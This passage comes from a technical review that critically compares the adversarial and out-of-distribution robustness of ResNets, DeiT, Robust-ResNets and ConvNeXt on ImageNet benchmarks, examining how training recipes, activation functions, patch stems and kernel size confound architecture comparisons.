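Bai and colleagues attacked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, while Shao and colleagues attacked only 1,000. A score near 30% on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is too small to explain the difference between the studies. The transformers differed more. Shao and colleagues used the public ViT-S/16, which had 49 million parameters and was pretrained on ImageNet-21k. In an appendix, they also attacked the public DeiT-S, which has the same design as the one Bai and colleagues trained, and it scored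 30.2%. Replacing ViT-S/16 with DeiT-S therefore cuts the lead over the same CNN from 35 points to 17.

The other 13 points of the gap disappeared when Bai and colleagues trained both networks themselves. Their DeiT-S scored 8 points below the public one, and their ResNet-50 scored nearly 5 points above the public variant. Shorter training and lighter regularisation probably explain part of the drop for DeiT-S, and differences in image processing may explain some too. Training can move scores that far at this radius. In the same appendix, the public DeiT-S trained with a CNN teacher scored 43.1%, 13 points more than the version without a teacher. That difference is three times the gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 here.

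The remaining 4 points cannot be attributed to architecture alone either. In this test ResNet-50 was still trained with SGD and without strong augmentation, and Bai and colleagues report no results for an attack at 0.001 on a ResNet-50 trained with DeiT's augmentations. They also give one figure per network, with no spread over repeated training runs. Their result shows that most of the published gap came from the choice of checkpoints, but not whether the rest came from attention, augmentation or GELU.

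### Adversarial training and the activation function

Since both networks scored zero at 4/255, Bai and colleagues turned to adversarial training at that radius, using a single PGD step to perturb each training image. At first, DeiT-S reached only about 4% accuracy against a five-step PGD attack, because strong augmentation and adversarial perturbations together made the images too hard to learn from. Bai and colleagues then started with weak augmentation and strengthened it over the first ten epochs, for example by raising the magnitude of RandAugment's distortions from 1 to 9. Accuracy against the same attack rose to about 44%.

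ResNet-50 trained without trouble on its own recipe, but it was clearly less robust than DeiT-S. Then they replaced its ReLU activations with GELU and changed nothing else:

| Adversarially trained network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.77% | 38.70% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.38% | 44.01% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
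| DeiT-S (GELU) | 66.50% | 43.95% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

The new activation function raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 9 points and closed the gap, leaving scores of 35.51% and 35.50%, a difference of five images out of 50,000. DeiT-S had led the ReLU network by 9 points against AutoAttack but only 5 against five steps of PGD, so the weaker test would have understated the original difference.

The two functions differ mainly around zero:

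$$\text{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x),\qquad \text{GELU}(x)=x\,\Phi(x)$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 as *x* passes zero, while the slope of GELU changes smoothly. The jump matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training, because adversarial training uses gradients both to find the attack and to update the weights.

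Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, had already found this in CNNs, a year earlier. (Two of them, Cihang Xie and Alan Yuille, were also on the later team.) They trained a ResNet-50 with nearly the same recipe, a single PGD step at 4/255 and 100 passes with SGD. To isolate the role of the gradient, they kept ReLU when the network computed its output and replaced only its slope with that of a smooth function, called Parametric Softplus:

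$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(1+e^{\alpha x}\right),\qquad f'(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha x}},\qquad \alpha=10$$

When the input to a unit moves from −0.05 to 0.05, the slope of ReLU goes from 0 to 1, and this one goes from 0.38 to 0.62. They tried the smooth slope in the attack step, in the weight update and in both, and then measured accuracy against 200 steps of PGD:

| Where training used the smooth slope | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
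|---|---|---|
| nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| attack step only | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| weight update only | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Better gradients helped in both places, but more in the weight update. Using Parametric Softplus for the output as well raised robust accuracy to 38.7%. SiLU, which multiplies *x* by a smooth step between 0 and 1, was the best of the smooth functions they tried and reached 42.3%.

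Xie and colleagues also tested whether more computation during training could make up for using ReLU. A second attack step added only 0.6 points of robust accuracy. Doubling the length of training raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.8 points. Neither change improved robust accuracy as much as replacing ReLU did.

The benefit depends on the rest of the training, though. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) compared ReLU with three smooth functions, including GELU, and paid particular attention to weight decay. Under a baseline form of adversarial training, ReLU did better in most combinations of dataset and network size. Under a more advanced form, the smooth functions did better, especially SiLU. Bai and colleagues found the 9-point difference with one particular recipe on ImageNet, and a different recipe might shrink or even reverse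 it.

The exact tie is also partly luck. The ResNet-50 that Xie and colleagues trained with SiLU kept 42.3% accuracy against 200 steps of PGD, while DeiT-S kept 40.3% against 100 steps. The 2-point gap means little because these are separate experiments, but the results suggest that a ResNet-50 with a well-chosen activation function can do at least as well as DeiT-S.

Shao and colleagues found a similar result on a smaller scale. They adversarially trained a ViT on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 20 epochs, starting from ImageNet weights. Its accuracy against AutoAttack was 47.6%, compared with 44.4% for a small ResNet and 48.4% for a much larger one, WideResNet-34-10. The ViT was more accurate than the WideResNet on clean images (85.9% against 80.3%), but it was no more robust, even though they had reported robustness for ordinarily trained ViTs.

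These results weaken the frequency explanation for adversarially trained networks. Park and Kim found that attention layers mostly damp high frequencies and that convolutions amplify them. If the damping protected a network at 4/255, DeiT-S should have stayed ahead of a ResNet-50 with GELU, but the two tied. However, adversarial training also changes which frequencies a network is vulnerable to, so the tie doesn't rule out some protection at a quarter of a grey level, the range in which the explanation arose.

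### In what sense the training matched

In Bai and colleagues' adversarial experiments, the main parts of DeiT's recipe, the optimizer and the augmentation, did not transfer to ResNet-50. Adversarial training collapsed with AdamW, and with RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix it became very unstable and sometimes collapsed. The GELU activation did transfer, but it is part of the network, not the training recipe. Their summary that CNNs become as robust as transformers if they properly adopt transformers' training recipes therefore describes the result loosely.

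The researchers also trained DeiT-S adversarially on the CNN's recipe, with SGD, a stepwise learning rate and no strong augmentation. Its accuracy against 100 steps of PGD fell from 40.3% to 31.9%, and its clean accuracy fell to 59.9%. They attributed the drop to overfitting and to a mismatch between SGD and attention, whose gradients are so uneven that one learning rate for all weights works badly. On the same recipe, ResNet-50 with GELU kept 40.3% accuracy against the attack. Which network does better therefore depends on which recipe they share, a comparison the researchers don't develop. The CNN led by 8 points on its own recipe but didn't train at all on the transformer's.

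The published tie comes from training each network on a recipe that suits it, which is reasonable but is not a controlled experiment on training. The searches were also uneven, because DeiT-S got a warm-up designed to rescue its training, while Bai and colleagues report no similar attempt for ResNet-50. They describe ResNet-50's collapse under AdamW before they introduce GELU, so they apparently didn't repeat that test with the GELU version.

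Convolution itself probably doesn't cause the collapse. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes ConvNeXt-L, a modern CNN adversarially trained for 300 epochs with AdamW and strong augmentation. The ResNet-101 in the same study had a shorter schedule with SGD, so comparisons with older CNNs still involve unequal training recipes.

People who cite the 2021 result often miss that its adversarial tie came from two different training settings. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), a review, states that the experiment unified all hyperparameters, optimizers and augmentation, and that AdamW and strong augmentation made the CNN as robust as the transformer. Neither claim is true of the adversarial training. Shao and colleagues make a similar mistake for the opposite purpose, when they defend their use of public checkpoints. They contrast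 it with the "same training setting for all models" in the later 2021 study and argue that a single setting could favour one family. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer* also criticises aligning the training of two families where it damages the performance of either. This objection does not apply to the adversarial tie, because the two models did not share a setting.

A CNN of about the same size as DeiT-S matches its robustness at 4/255 when it uses a smooth activation function, so attention is not necessary for that level of robustness. When both models use their default components, DeiT-S is more robust. That advantage comes from its architecture, but not from the part that the 2021 explanations singled out.

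### Patches pasted onto the picture

A second kind of attack changes only a small area of the image but can change it by any amount. Bai and colleagues used the Texture Patch Attack, which takes textured patches from a prepared dictionary and optimises their pattern to cause an error. They allowed four patches covering at most 10% of the image and tested the attack on networks with ordinary training. ResNet-50 kept 19.7% accuracy and DeiT-S kept 47.7%.

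A gap of 28 points, under an attack made of texture, looks like good evidence for the texture explanation. But CutMix pastes pieces of other pictures into the training images, so DeiT-S had practised on something similar. To find out how much this mattered, they trained ResNet-50 with every combination of the three augmentations:

| Network and augmentation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the patch attack |
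|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 76.9% | 19.7% |
| ResNet-50, RandAugment | 77.5% | 24.3% |
| ResNet-50, Mixup | 75.9% | 31.5% |
| ResNet-50, RandAugment and Mixup | 75.7% | 31.7% |
| ResNet-50, Mixup and CutMix | 77.1% | 39.8% |
| ResNet-50, all three | 76.4% | 48.6% |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 77.2% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50, RandAugment and CutMix | 76.7% | 52.4% |
| DeiT-S, all three | 76.8% | 47.7% |

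CutMix alone closed the gap. The 52.4% that Bai and colleagues emphasise is ResNet-50's best result from eight runs, while DeiT-S had only one run and might also have improved without Mixup. A fairer comparison gives both networks all three augmentations, in which case ResNet-50 has 48.6% and DeiT-S 47.7%. With ten patches instead of four, the best ResNet-50 kept 34.5%, 5.6 points more than DeiT-S.

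This is the study's clearest case of training producing a supposed property of an architecture, because the cause is strictly part of the training recipe and the ResNet-50 needed no new components. It also strengthens the suspicion that augmentation produced much of DeiT-S's lead in the occlusion test of Naseer and colleagues.

### How much of the out-of-distribution gap the recipe closes

With training aligned, the robustness gaps between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S disappeared under adversarial training and under patch attack. On corrupted, hard and stylised images that no attacker had altered, the gap narrowed but did not close.

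Bai and colleagues first trained ResNet-50 with DeiT's full recipe. This helped only a little, so they searched for a better one, changing the learning-rate schedule, then the optimizer, then the augmentation. The table reports these steps, with mean corruption error (lower is better) for ImageNet-C and accuracy for the other benchmarks.

| Network and recipe | ImageNet | ImageNet-C (error) | ImageNet-A | Stylized-ImageNet |
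|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, SGD, step decay | 76.9% | 57.9 | 3.2% | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, SGD, cosine decay | 77.4% | 56.9 | 3.3% | 8.4% |
| ResNet-50, AdamW, cosine decay | 76.4% | 59.3 | 3.1% | 8.1% |
| ResNet-50, DeiT's full recipe | 76.3% | 55.6 | 4.5% | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, SGD, cosine, all three augmentations | 76.4% | 54.0 | 5.5% | 9.1% |
| ResNet-50, SGD, cosine, RandAugment and CutMix | 76.7% | 56.3 | 6.3% | 7.1% |
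| ResNet-50, SGD, cosine, Mixup and CutMix | 77.1% | 55.1 | 6.1% | 8.8% |
| ResNet-50, SGD, cosine, RandAugment and Mixup | 75.7% | 52.3 | 6.3% | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 48.0 | 12.2% | 13.0% |

They took the version with RandAugment and Mixup as the best ResNet-50. It lowered the error on ImageNet-C from 57.9 to 52.3, which closed 57% of the original 9.9-point gap to DeiT-S (48.0).

| Benchmark | Original gap | Gap with the best ResNet recipe | Closed by the best recipe | Closed by DeiT's full recipe |
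|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 9.9 | 4.3 | 57% | 23% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 4.7 | 2.2 | 53% | none |
| ImageNet-A | 9.0 | 5.9 | 34% | 14% |

Bai and colleagues wrote that tuning the training has only "subtle effects" here. That understates their results, since tuning closed more than half of the gap on two of the three benchmarks. They were right that it didn't close the gap completely.

The remaining gaps are stronger evidence on some benchmarks than on others. ImageNet-A is the least informative because its makers selected images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and any other ResNet-50 probably makes many of the same errors. Part of the 5.9-point gap may therefore reflect the selection. ImageNet-C doesn't have this problem, but the best ResNet-50 was about a point less accurate on clean images, which raises its mean corruption error.

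They chose the winning augmentation by its scores on the benchmarks themselves, which inflates ResNet-50's results. But the search could also have understated ResNet-50's robustness, because they tried only a handful of recipes and did not vary the activation function. GELU had added 9 points in the adversarial comparison, and they report no out-of-distribution results for a ResNet-50 that uses it.

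The effects of the augmentations also varied across robustness tests. The ResNet-50 with RandAugment and CutMix beat DeiT-S under the patch attack, but of the strongly augmented versions in the table it had the highest error on ImageNet-C and the lowest accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet.

### Larger networks, distillation and a hybrid

Bai and colleagues also checked whether model size explained the remaining gap. DeiT-S beat a ResNet-101, which has twice its parameters, on all three benchmarks when the ResNet was trained with DeiT's full recipe. The results were much closer with the recipe that suited ResNets best. According to the scores published with their code, that ResNet-101 had an error of 47.4 on ImageNet-C against 48.0 for DeiT-S, and accuracies of 11.5% against 12.2% on ImageNet-A and 13.3% against 13.0% on Stylized-ImageNet. A CNN can therefore match DeiT-S on these benchmarks, but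 this one needed about 45 million parameters.

They also tried distillation, which trains a student network to reproduce a teacher's outputs. A ResNet-50 trained to reproduce DeiT-S's outputs reached nearly the same clean accuracy (76.7%), but its error on ImageNet-C was 54.2 and its accuracy on ImageNet-A was only 5.2%. When the roles were reversed, DeiT-S kept most of its robustness, with an error of 49.3 and an accuracy of 10.9%, although its ResNet-50 teacher was less robust (55.6 and 4.5%). They concluded that training can't transfer the transformer's robustness to a ResNet. However, the ResNet student was at a disadvantage because it was trained with DeiT's recipe. The ResNet-50 trained with the best recipe and no teacher did better than this student on all three benchmarks.

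The hybrid network fed the output of a ResNet-18's convolutional layers into a small DeiT, with about 21 million parameters in total. Trained with DeiT's recipe, it beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 points on Stylized-ImageNet but remained below DeiT-S. So the transformer layers helped, but on ImageNet-A they closed only about a seventh of the 7.7-point gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S under that recipe.

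### Training for 300 passes

A run of 100 passes is short for a transformer, so Bai and colleagues repeated the comparison with DeiT's usual 300. DeiT-S then beat ResNet-50 on clean images too, and they compared it with larger ResNets of similar clean accuracy instead:

| Network, 300 passes | ImageNet | ImageNet-C (error) | ImageNet-A | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.1% | 50.3 | 8.8% | 9.5% |
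| ResNet-101 | 80.2% | 45.8 | 17.6% | 11.9% |
| DeiT-S | 79.9% | 42.8 | 19.2% | 15.1% |
| ResNet-200 | 82.1% | 40.8 | 23.8% | 13.6% |
| DeiT-B | 81.8% | 38.0 | 27.9% | 17.9% |

The transformers led on every benchmark at equal clean accuracy. DeiT-S led ResNet-101 by 3.0 points on ImageNet-C, 3.2 on Stylized-ImageNet and 1.6 on ImageNet-A. The ResNets used DeiT's training recipe, which was not the best one for ResNet-50 in 100-epoch training, so a better recipe might narrow these leads.

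Bai and colleagues concluded that the transformer's "self-attention-like architectures" explain the out-of-distribution gap that remains when training is aligned. Their experiments support only the weaker claim that something in the architecture explains the gap. DeiT-S differs from ResNet-50 in its patch stem, activation function, normalisation and block layout as well as in attention, and they did not vary any of these separately in the out-of-distribution tests.

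## Convolutional networks rebuilt with transformer design choices

Two members of Bai and colleagues' team, Yutong Bai and Cihang Xie, went on with new colleagues to ask which parts of the transformer produce the remaining out-of-distribution gap. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2023, kept attention out and moved other transformer features into a ResNet. (This is not the Wang whose team analysed smoothing in deep ViTs.)

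They trained every network of DeiT-S's scale with DeiT's 300-epoch recipe. They also kept computation similar, at 4.1 to 5.0 billion arithmetic operations per image for nearly all of these networks. Bai and colleagues had found that DeiT's recipe isn't the best one for a ResNet-50, so using it favours the transformer, if anything.

Before borrowing anything else, they replaced the ResNet's 3×3 convolutions with depth-wise ones, which filter each channel separately, so the 1×1 convolutions do all the mixing between channels. This saves a lot of computation, which they used to widen the layers and add blocks. They built four versions of the block. The depth-wise version keeps ResNet's narrow middle. The inverted version makes the middle four times wider than the ends. The "up" version is an inverted block with the depth-wise convolution moved to the front, as in ConvNeXt, and the "down" version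 moves it to the back.

| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C (error) | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 9.9% | 51.2 | 39.2% | 27.7% |
| Depth-wise | 79.7% | 10.6% | 50.1 | 41.3% | 29.1% |
| Inverted | 80.0% | 10.8% | 47.7 | 41.9% | 29.4% |
| Up | 79.7% | 12.9% | 47.9 | 42.9% | 30.8% |
| Down | 79.6% | 12.1% | 49.0 | 42.5% | 29.5% |
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 16.2% | 42.8 | 41.9% | 29.1% |

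Wang and colleagues describe these four CNNs as still much less robust than DeiT-S. That is true on Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet-C, but on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch the new blocks had closed the gap before patches or large kernels were added.

### Patch stems of 4, 8 and 16 pixels

They then replaced the ResNet stem with a ViT-style patch stem and varied the patch size.

| Block | ImageNet-C error, ResNet stem | 4-pixel patches | 8-pixel patches | 16-pixel patches | Clean accuracy, ResNet stem | Clean accuracy, 16-pixel patches |
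|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-wise | 50.1 | 51.2 | 47.6 | 44.3 | 79.7% | 78.5% |
| Inverted | 47.7 | 48.8 | 45.4 | 42.5 | 80.0% | 77.9% |
| Up | 47.9 | 48.9 | 46.3 | 43.9 | 79.7% | 77.9% |
| Down | 49.0 | 48.6 | 46.2 | 43.8 | 79.6% | 78.0% |

Patches of 4 pixels, the size in Swin and ConvNeXt, made three of the four networks slightly worse on ImageNet-C. Patches of 16 pixels lowered the mean corruption error by 4 to 6 points and raised accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet by 4 to 6 points, but they lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 to 2.1 points. The mean corruption error includes mistakes that the networks also make on clean images, so its drop understates the gain in robustness.

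The patch stem also changes the layers after the first. Wang and colleagues kept the final feature map at 7×7, so a network with 16-pixel patches works on a 14×14 grid from the start, compared with 56×56 after the ResNet stem. A 3×3 filter in the first stage then spans 48 pixels of the image instead of 12. They also added blocks to the third stage to keep the computation equal.

An appendix reports results for a convolutional stem of four small filters, each halving the resolution, which produces the same 14×14 grid. This stem kept clean accuracy at 79.1% to 79.9% and brought nearly the whole gain on Stylized-ImageNet, but the error on ImageNet-C stayed between 46.2 and 49.0, close to that of the original networks. The coarse grid therefore seems to produce the gain on stylised images, while the gain on corrupted images depends on cutting the pixels into separate patches.

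Wang and colleagues say of patch size "the larger the better", but they tested patches only up to 16 pixels. Bhojanapalli and colleagues had found ViTs with 32-pixel patches less robust than those with 16-pixel patches. The preference for patch stems also does not carry over to transformers. *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (2021) reports that replacing the patch stem of a small DeiT with one that captures low-level detail, such as a convolutional stem, improved both clean accuracy and robustness. *Robust Principles* (2023) found that a convolutional stem also beat a patch stem in adversarially trained CNNs.

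### Larger kernels

Attention operates on the whole feature map at once, and the closest a CNN can come is to use larger filters. Wang and colleagues enlarged the depth-wise filters from 3×3 to 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13. Clean accuracy and robustness generally rose together, and the gains levelled off at the largest sizes, though they show this only as curves. Depth-wise filters make the experiment practical because going from 3×3 to 13×13 adds only about 0.3 billion operations in most of these networks. In an ordinary ResNet-50, going from 3×3 to just 5×5 raises the total from 4.1 to 7.4 billion.

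In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment. They trained the smallest standard ConvNeXt on ImageNet for 120 epochs, changing only the kernel size.

| Kernel | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 79.4% | 5.2% | 28.9% |
| 7×7 | 80.7% | 7.8% | 29.9% |
| 13×13 | 81.3% | 9.9% | 31.0% |
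| 31×31 | 81.4% | 10.2% | 31.3% |
| 51×51 | 81.6% | 10.7% | 31.8% |

Kernels of 13×13 already gave most of the gain. The total gain on ImageNet-R was 2.9 points, barely more than the 2.2 points on clean images, so larger kernels here mostly improved classification overall, with some extra benefit on ImageNet-A.

Their other comparison shows a much bigger effect. They trained a copy of RepLKNet, a CNN with 31×31 kernels, using 3×3 kernels instead. The copy was less accurate on ImageNet-C (39.1% versus 49.2%), ImageNet-R (32.9% versus 43.9%) and ImageNet-A (14.6% versus 29.4%). They kept the augmentation and schedule the same, but the 31×31 network had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and they mention that they had the resources to run kernel ablations only on the standard ImageNet set. If that limitation applies to this experiment, part of the gap comes from the difference in training data.

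### Fewer activation and normalisation layers

A ResNet block has a normalisation layer and a ReLU after each of its three convolutions. Transformer blocks have fewer of both. Wang and colleagues kept only one of the three ReLUs and tried it in each of the three positions, in all four block designs.

Seven of the twelve resulting networks failed badly. In the up design, for example, keeping only the first ReLU reduced clean accuracy from 79.7% to 67.8% and raised the ImageNet-C error from 47.9 to 65.0. The other five lost at most 0.3 points of clean accuracy. In every design, the best place for the single ReLU was after the convolution that widens the channels. One plausible reason is that a ReLU sets every negative value to zero, which does less harm in a layer with many channels than in a narrow one.

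They then kept one normalisation layer as well. Placing it after the first convolution usually worked best, but the differences were small. The table of these results also seems to contain a copying mistake, since two rows for the up design match two rows for the inverted design in all five scores. The conclusion about the up design's best position therefore has less support than it appears to.

Using one ReLU and one normalisation layer per block raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 2.0 to 4.3 points. The effect on ImageNet-C ranged from 0.7 points in the inverted design to 2.9 in the up design. Training ran up to 23% faster.

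### Robust-ResNet against DeiT-S

The final networks, called Robust-ResNets, combine 16-pixel patches, 11×11 kernels (7×7 in the inverted design, where larger kernels made training unstable), and one ReLU and one normalisation layer per block.

| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C (error) | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 16.2% | 42.8 | 41.9% | 29.1% |
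| Robust-ResNet, depth-wise | 79.4% | 18.6% | 42.3 | 45.9% | 33.0% |
| Robust-ResNet, inverted | 79.0% | 19.5% | 42.1 | 45.9% | 32.8% |
| Robust-ResNet, up | 79.2% | 20.2% | 40.9 | 48.7% | 35.2% |
| Robust-ResNet, down | 79.9% | 19.3% | 41.6 | 46.0% | 32.8% |

All four CNNs beat DeiT-S on all four benchmarks, but the lead on ImageNet-C is small, only half a point for the depth-wise version. Wang and colleagues trained each Robust-ResNet three times with different random seeds and found average ImageNet-C errors of 41.2 to 41.9, with standard deviations between 0.2 and 0.6. The average lead is 0.9 to 1.6 points, but they give no spread for DeiT-S, so it is safer to call the result on corrupted images a tie. On the other three benchmarks, the leads are 3 points or more and the standard deviations are 0.6 or less.

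Wang and colleagues write that the three changes work even better together. Their appendix has the error for every pair, and on ImageNet-C the picture is less tidy:

| Block | None of the three | Patches and fewer layers | Large kernels and fewer layers | Patches and large kernels | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-wise | 50.1 | 43.0 | 45.2 | 42.5 | 42.3 |
| Inverted | 47.7 | 41.7 | 46.7 | 41.1 | 42.1 |
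| Up | 47.9 | 41.5 | 42.9 | 43.7 | 40.9 |
| Down | 49.0 | 40.7 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 41.6 |

For the inverted and down designs, two of the three changes together did better than all three. Adding large kernels to a network that already had patches and fewer layers gave almost no improvement on ImageNet-C, but it added 1.3 to 2.4 points on Stylized-ImageNet. The patch stem made the most consistent difference. However, the up design with large kernels, fewer layers and an ordinary ResNet stem matched DeiT-S with an error of 42.9, and its clean accuracy of 81.4% was the highest in these ablations. A CNN can therefore match DeiT-S on corrupted images without patches, and it can also do so with 3×3 kernels, as the second column shows.

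### Larger networks, distillation and ImageNet-A

Wang and colleagues also scaled the designs up to the computation of DeiT-B. Three of the four larger Robust-ResNets clearly beat DeiT-B, with ImageNet-C errors of 35.1 to 35.6 against 37.9. The depth-wise version did worse than DeiT-B on ImageNet-C (38.8) and on Stylized-ImageNet. The larger networks were trained with the ConvNeXt-B recipe, while DeiT-B's clean accuracy of 81.8% matches the result of its own recipe, so the networks probably differ in training as well as architecture. Wang and colleagues report that DeiT's recipe brought no significant improvement at this scale, but they don't give the scores.

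"Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?" also repeated the distillation test in which Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 had failed to learn DeiT-S's robustness. With DeiT-S as teacher, the Robust-ResNets had errors of 41.0 to 42.4 and the four baseline CNNs had errors of 47.9 to 50.8, both close to their results without a teacher. The earlier failure therefore shows that a ResNet's design limits its robustness, but the design change it needs is not necessarily attention.

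Another appendix experiment added parallel branches to each large-kernel layer during training and merged them into a single filter afterwards, so the finished network had the same plain design as before. This lowered the down version's ImageNet-C error from 41.6 to 38.1, a drop three times the size of its original lead over DeiT-S, but slightly raised the up version's error, from 40.9 to 41.4.

The main comparison omits ImageNet-A, one of the three benchmarks on which Bai and colleagues had found the gap. In the appendix, DeiT-S scores 19.9% on it, the Robust-ResNets 11.8% to 14.0% and ResNet-50 7.0%, so the best Robust-ResNet closed only about half of the gap. When the input size was increased from 224 to 320 pixels, the Robust-ResNets reached 19.0% to 22.3% and DeiT-S 23.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that larger inputs help because the objects in ImageNet-A are smaller than usual, but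 they did not test this.

The omission matters because they chose the patch size and the positions of the remaining layers by their scores on the same four benchmarks they used to evaluate the final networks. This is harmless for the ReLUs, since the bad positions scored so much worse than the good ones. When choices differ by a point or less, picking the best of several inflates the result, and repeating the winner with new seeds doesn't correct this because the test images stay the same. ImageNet-A played no part in the published ablations, so it is the closest to an independent test, and the transformer still scores higher on it. The CNNs also went through dozens of variants, while DeiT-S stayed as Touvron and colleagues had designed it in 2020.

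Even so, the results count against the claim that self-attention is needed for DeiT-S's out-of-distribution robustness. On four of five benchmarks, a CNN with the same recipe and similar computation does as well as DeiT-S or better, and the selection effect is too small to account for leads of 4 to 7 points on ImageNet-R. Attention doesn't guarantee robustness either. The smallest standard Swin, with about the same computation, had an ImageNet-C error of 48.4 in Wang and colleagues' tests, no better than the inverted CNN before any of the three changes.

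The experiments do support the broader claim that architecture matters. With the training recipe fixed, changing only the network reduced a CNN's error from 51.2 to about 41, a larger gain than Bai and colleagues got by changing ResNet-50's recipe. But the effect may be specific to DeiT's recipe. Heavy augmentation and AdamW suit transformers, and a CNN that resembles a transformer may make better use of them. Wang and colleagues did not train the small Robust-ResNets on a conventional CNN recipe, which would show how much of the gain remains without DeiT's.

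### Whether patches and kernels hide fine detail

The frequency explanation could hold even without attention if large patches or kernels improve robustness by making a network rely less on fine detail. Wang and colleagues did not measure this. They did not filter images or add noise at particular frequencies, so the evidence has to come from other studies or from the design itself.

The stem's dimensions make the idea plausible. The first stage of these CNNs is 96 channels wide. If the stem's output has the same width, a 16×16 colour patch is reduced from 768 values to 96 and an 8×8 patch from 192 to 96, while a 4×4 patch has only 48 values and needs no reduction. Robustness gains followed the same order, with none at 4×4, some at 8×8 and the largest at 16×16. Since neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually alike, a stem that must discard seven eighths of its input would lose least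 by discarding mostly fine detail.

*Scaling Laws in Patchification* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), also coauthored by Cihang Xie, confirms that large patches lose useful information. Halving the patch side of DeiT-B from 16 to 8 pixels raised its ImageNet accuracy from 81.8% to 83.5%. Adventurer, a network without attention, rose from 82.6% with 16-pixel patches to 84.6% when every pixel was its own token. Smaller patches mean many more tokens and much more computation, which probably accounts for some of the gain. The tests used ordinary images, and they don't show that the lost information was fine detail or that losing it makes a network robust.

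A more direct experiment suggests the opposite. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* reports that blurring the test images raised a large ViT's shape bias from 60% to 96% but lowered its accuracy on 17 altered image sets from 78% to 72%. However, that network was trained on sharp images, and the images were blurred only at test time, whereas a patch stem is present throughout training.

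According to *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), putting a low-pass filter in front of a network makes it more robust to high-frequency corruptions and less robust to low-frequency ones. If a 16-pixel stem acts as such a filter, it should help with pixel noise and hurt with fog or reduced contrast. Nobody seems to have checked this on the Robust-ResNets. Wang and colleagues report only the average over all fifteen corruptions, which can't show this difference. Their results on drawings fit the filter idea poorly, because line drawings consist largely of sharp edges, and 16-pixel patches improved accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 1 to 3 points.

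Chen, Zhang and colleagues added random noise in narrow frequency bands, as Park and Kim had done, and reproduced their results for a ResNet and a ViT. RepLKNet, which has 31×31 kernels, lost no more than 6 points of accuracy over most of the frequency range. With noise at 70% of the maximum frequency, it lost 5.0 points, while ViT-B lost 6.6 and a copy of RepLKNet with 3×3 kernels lost 10.6. Large kernels thus made the CNN less sensitive to fine noise, as the frequency explanation requires, but did not give it the ViTs' weakness at low frequencies. If the network had simply shifted its reliance from fine detail to coarse structure, it should have become more sensitive to coarse noise. The HAT experiments on ViTs also showed that sensitivity to noise in a frequency band is not the same as use of that band.

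Large kernels may instead affect robustness by making networks rely more on shape and less on texture. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022), which introduced RepLKNet, reports a higher shape bias for the 31×31 network than for Swin, and nearly the same shape bias for a 3×3 version as for ResNet-152. It attributes these differences to the effective receptive field, the area of the image that actually influences a unit. This would explain why Swin, whose attention stays within small windows, has a lower shape bias than plain ViTs. On this account, shape bias comes from a large effective receptive field rather than from attention itself, but shape bias was a weak predictor of robustness in the tests by Morrison and colleagues and by Gavrikov and Keuper.

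## ConvNeXt against ViT and Swin, each at its best

Wang and colleagues trained their CNNs with the transformer's recipe. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, instead left every network its own recipe, because they thought a shared one handicaps one family or the other. They compared released versions of ViT, Swin, ConvNeXt and BiT, the large ResNets from the 2021 comparisons. Nearly all their tests used networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on the standard ImageNet set.

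Like the 2021 comparisons of released networks, this design can't separate the effects of architecture from those of training. The results for ViT-B/16 also probably understate what the architecture can do. The network classified 78.0% of clean images correctly, while the ViT-B/16s in two of the 2021 studies reached about 84% after pretraining on the same data.

### A digit beside a photograph

Pinto and colleagues first tested whether attention keeps a network from taking shortcuts. They joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph so that, for example, a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. Either half alone was enough to give the right answer. After fine-tuning the networks for three epochs, they replaced one half at a time with a random one. A network that uses only the digit should be unaffected by random photographs but fall to chance, 50%, with random digits.

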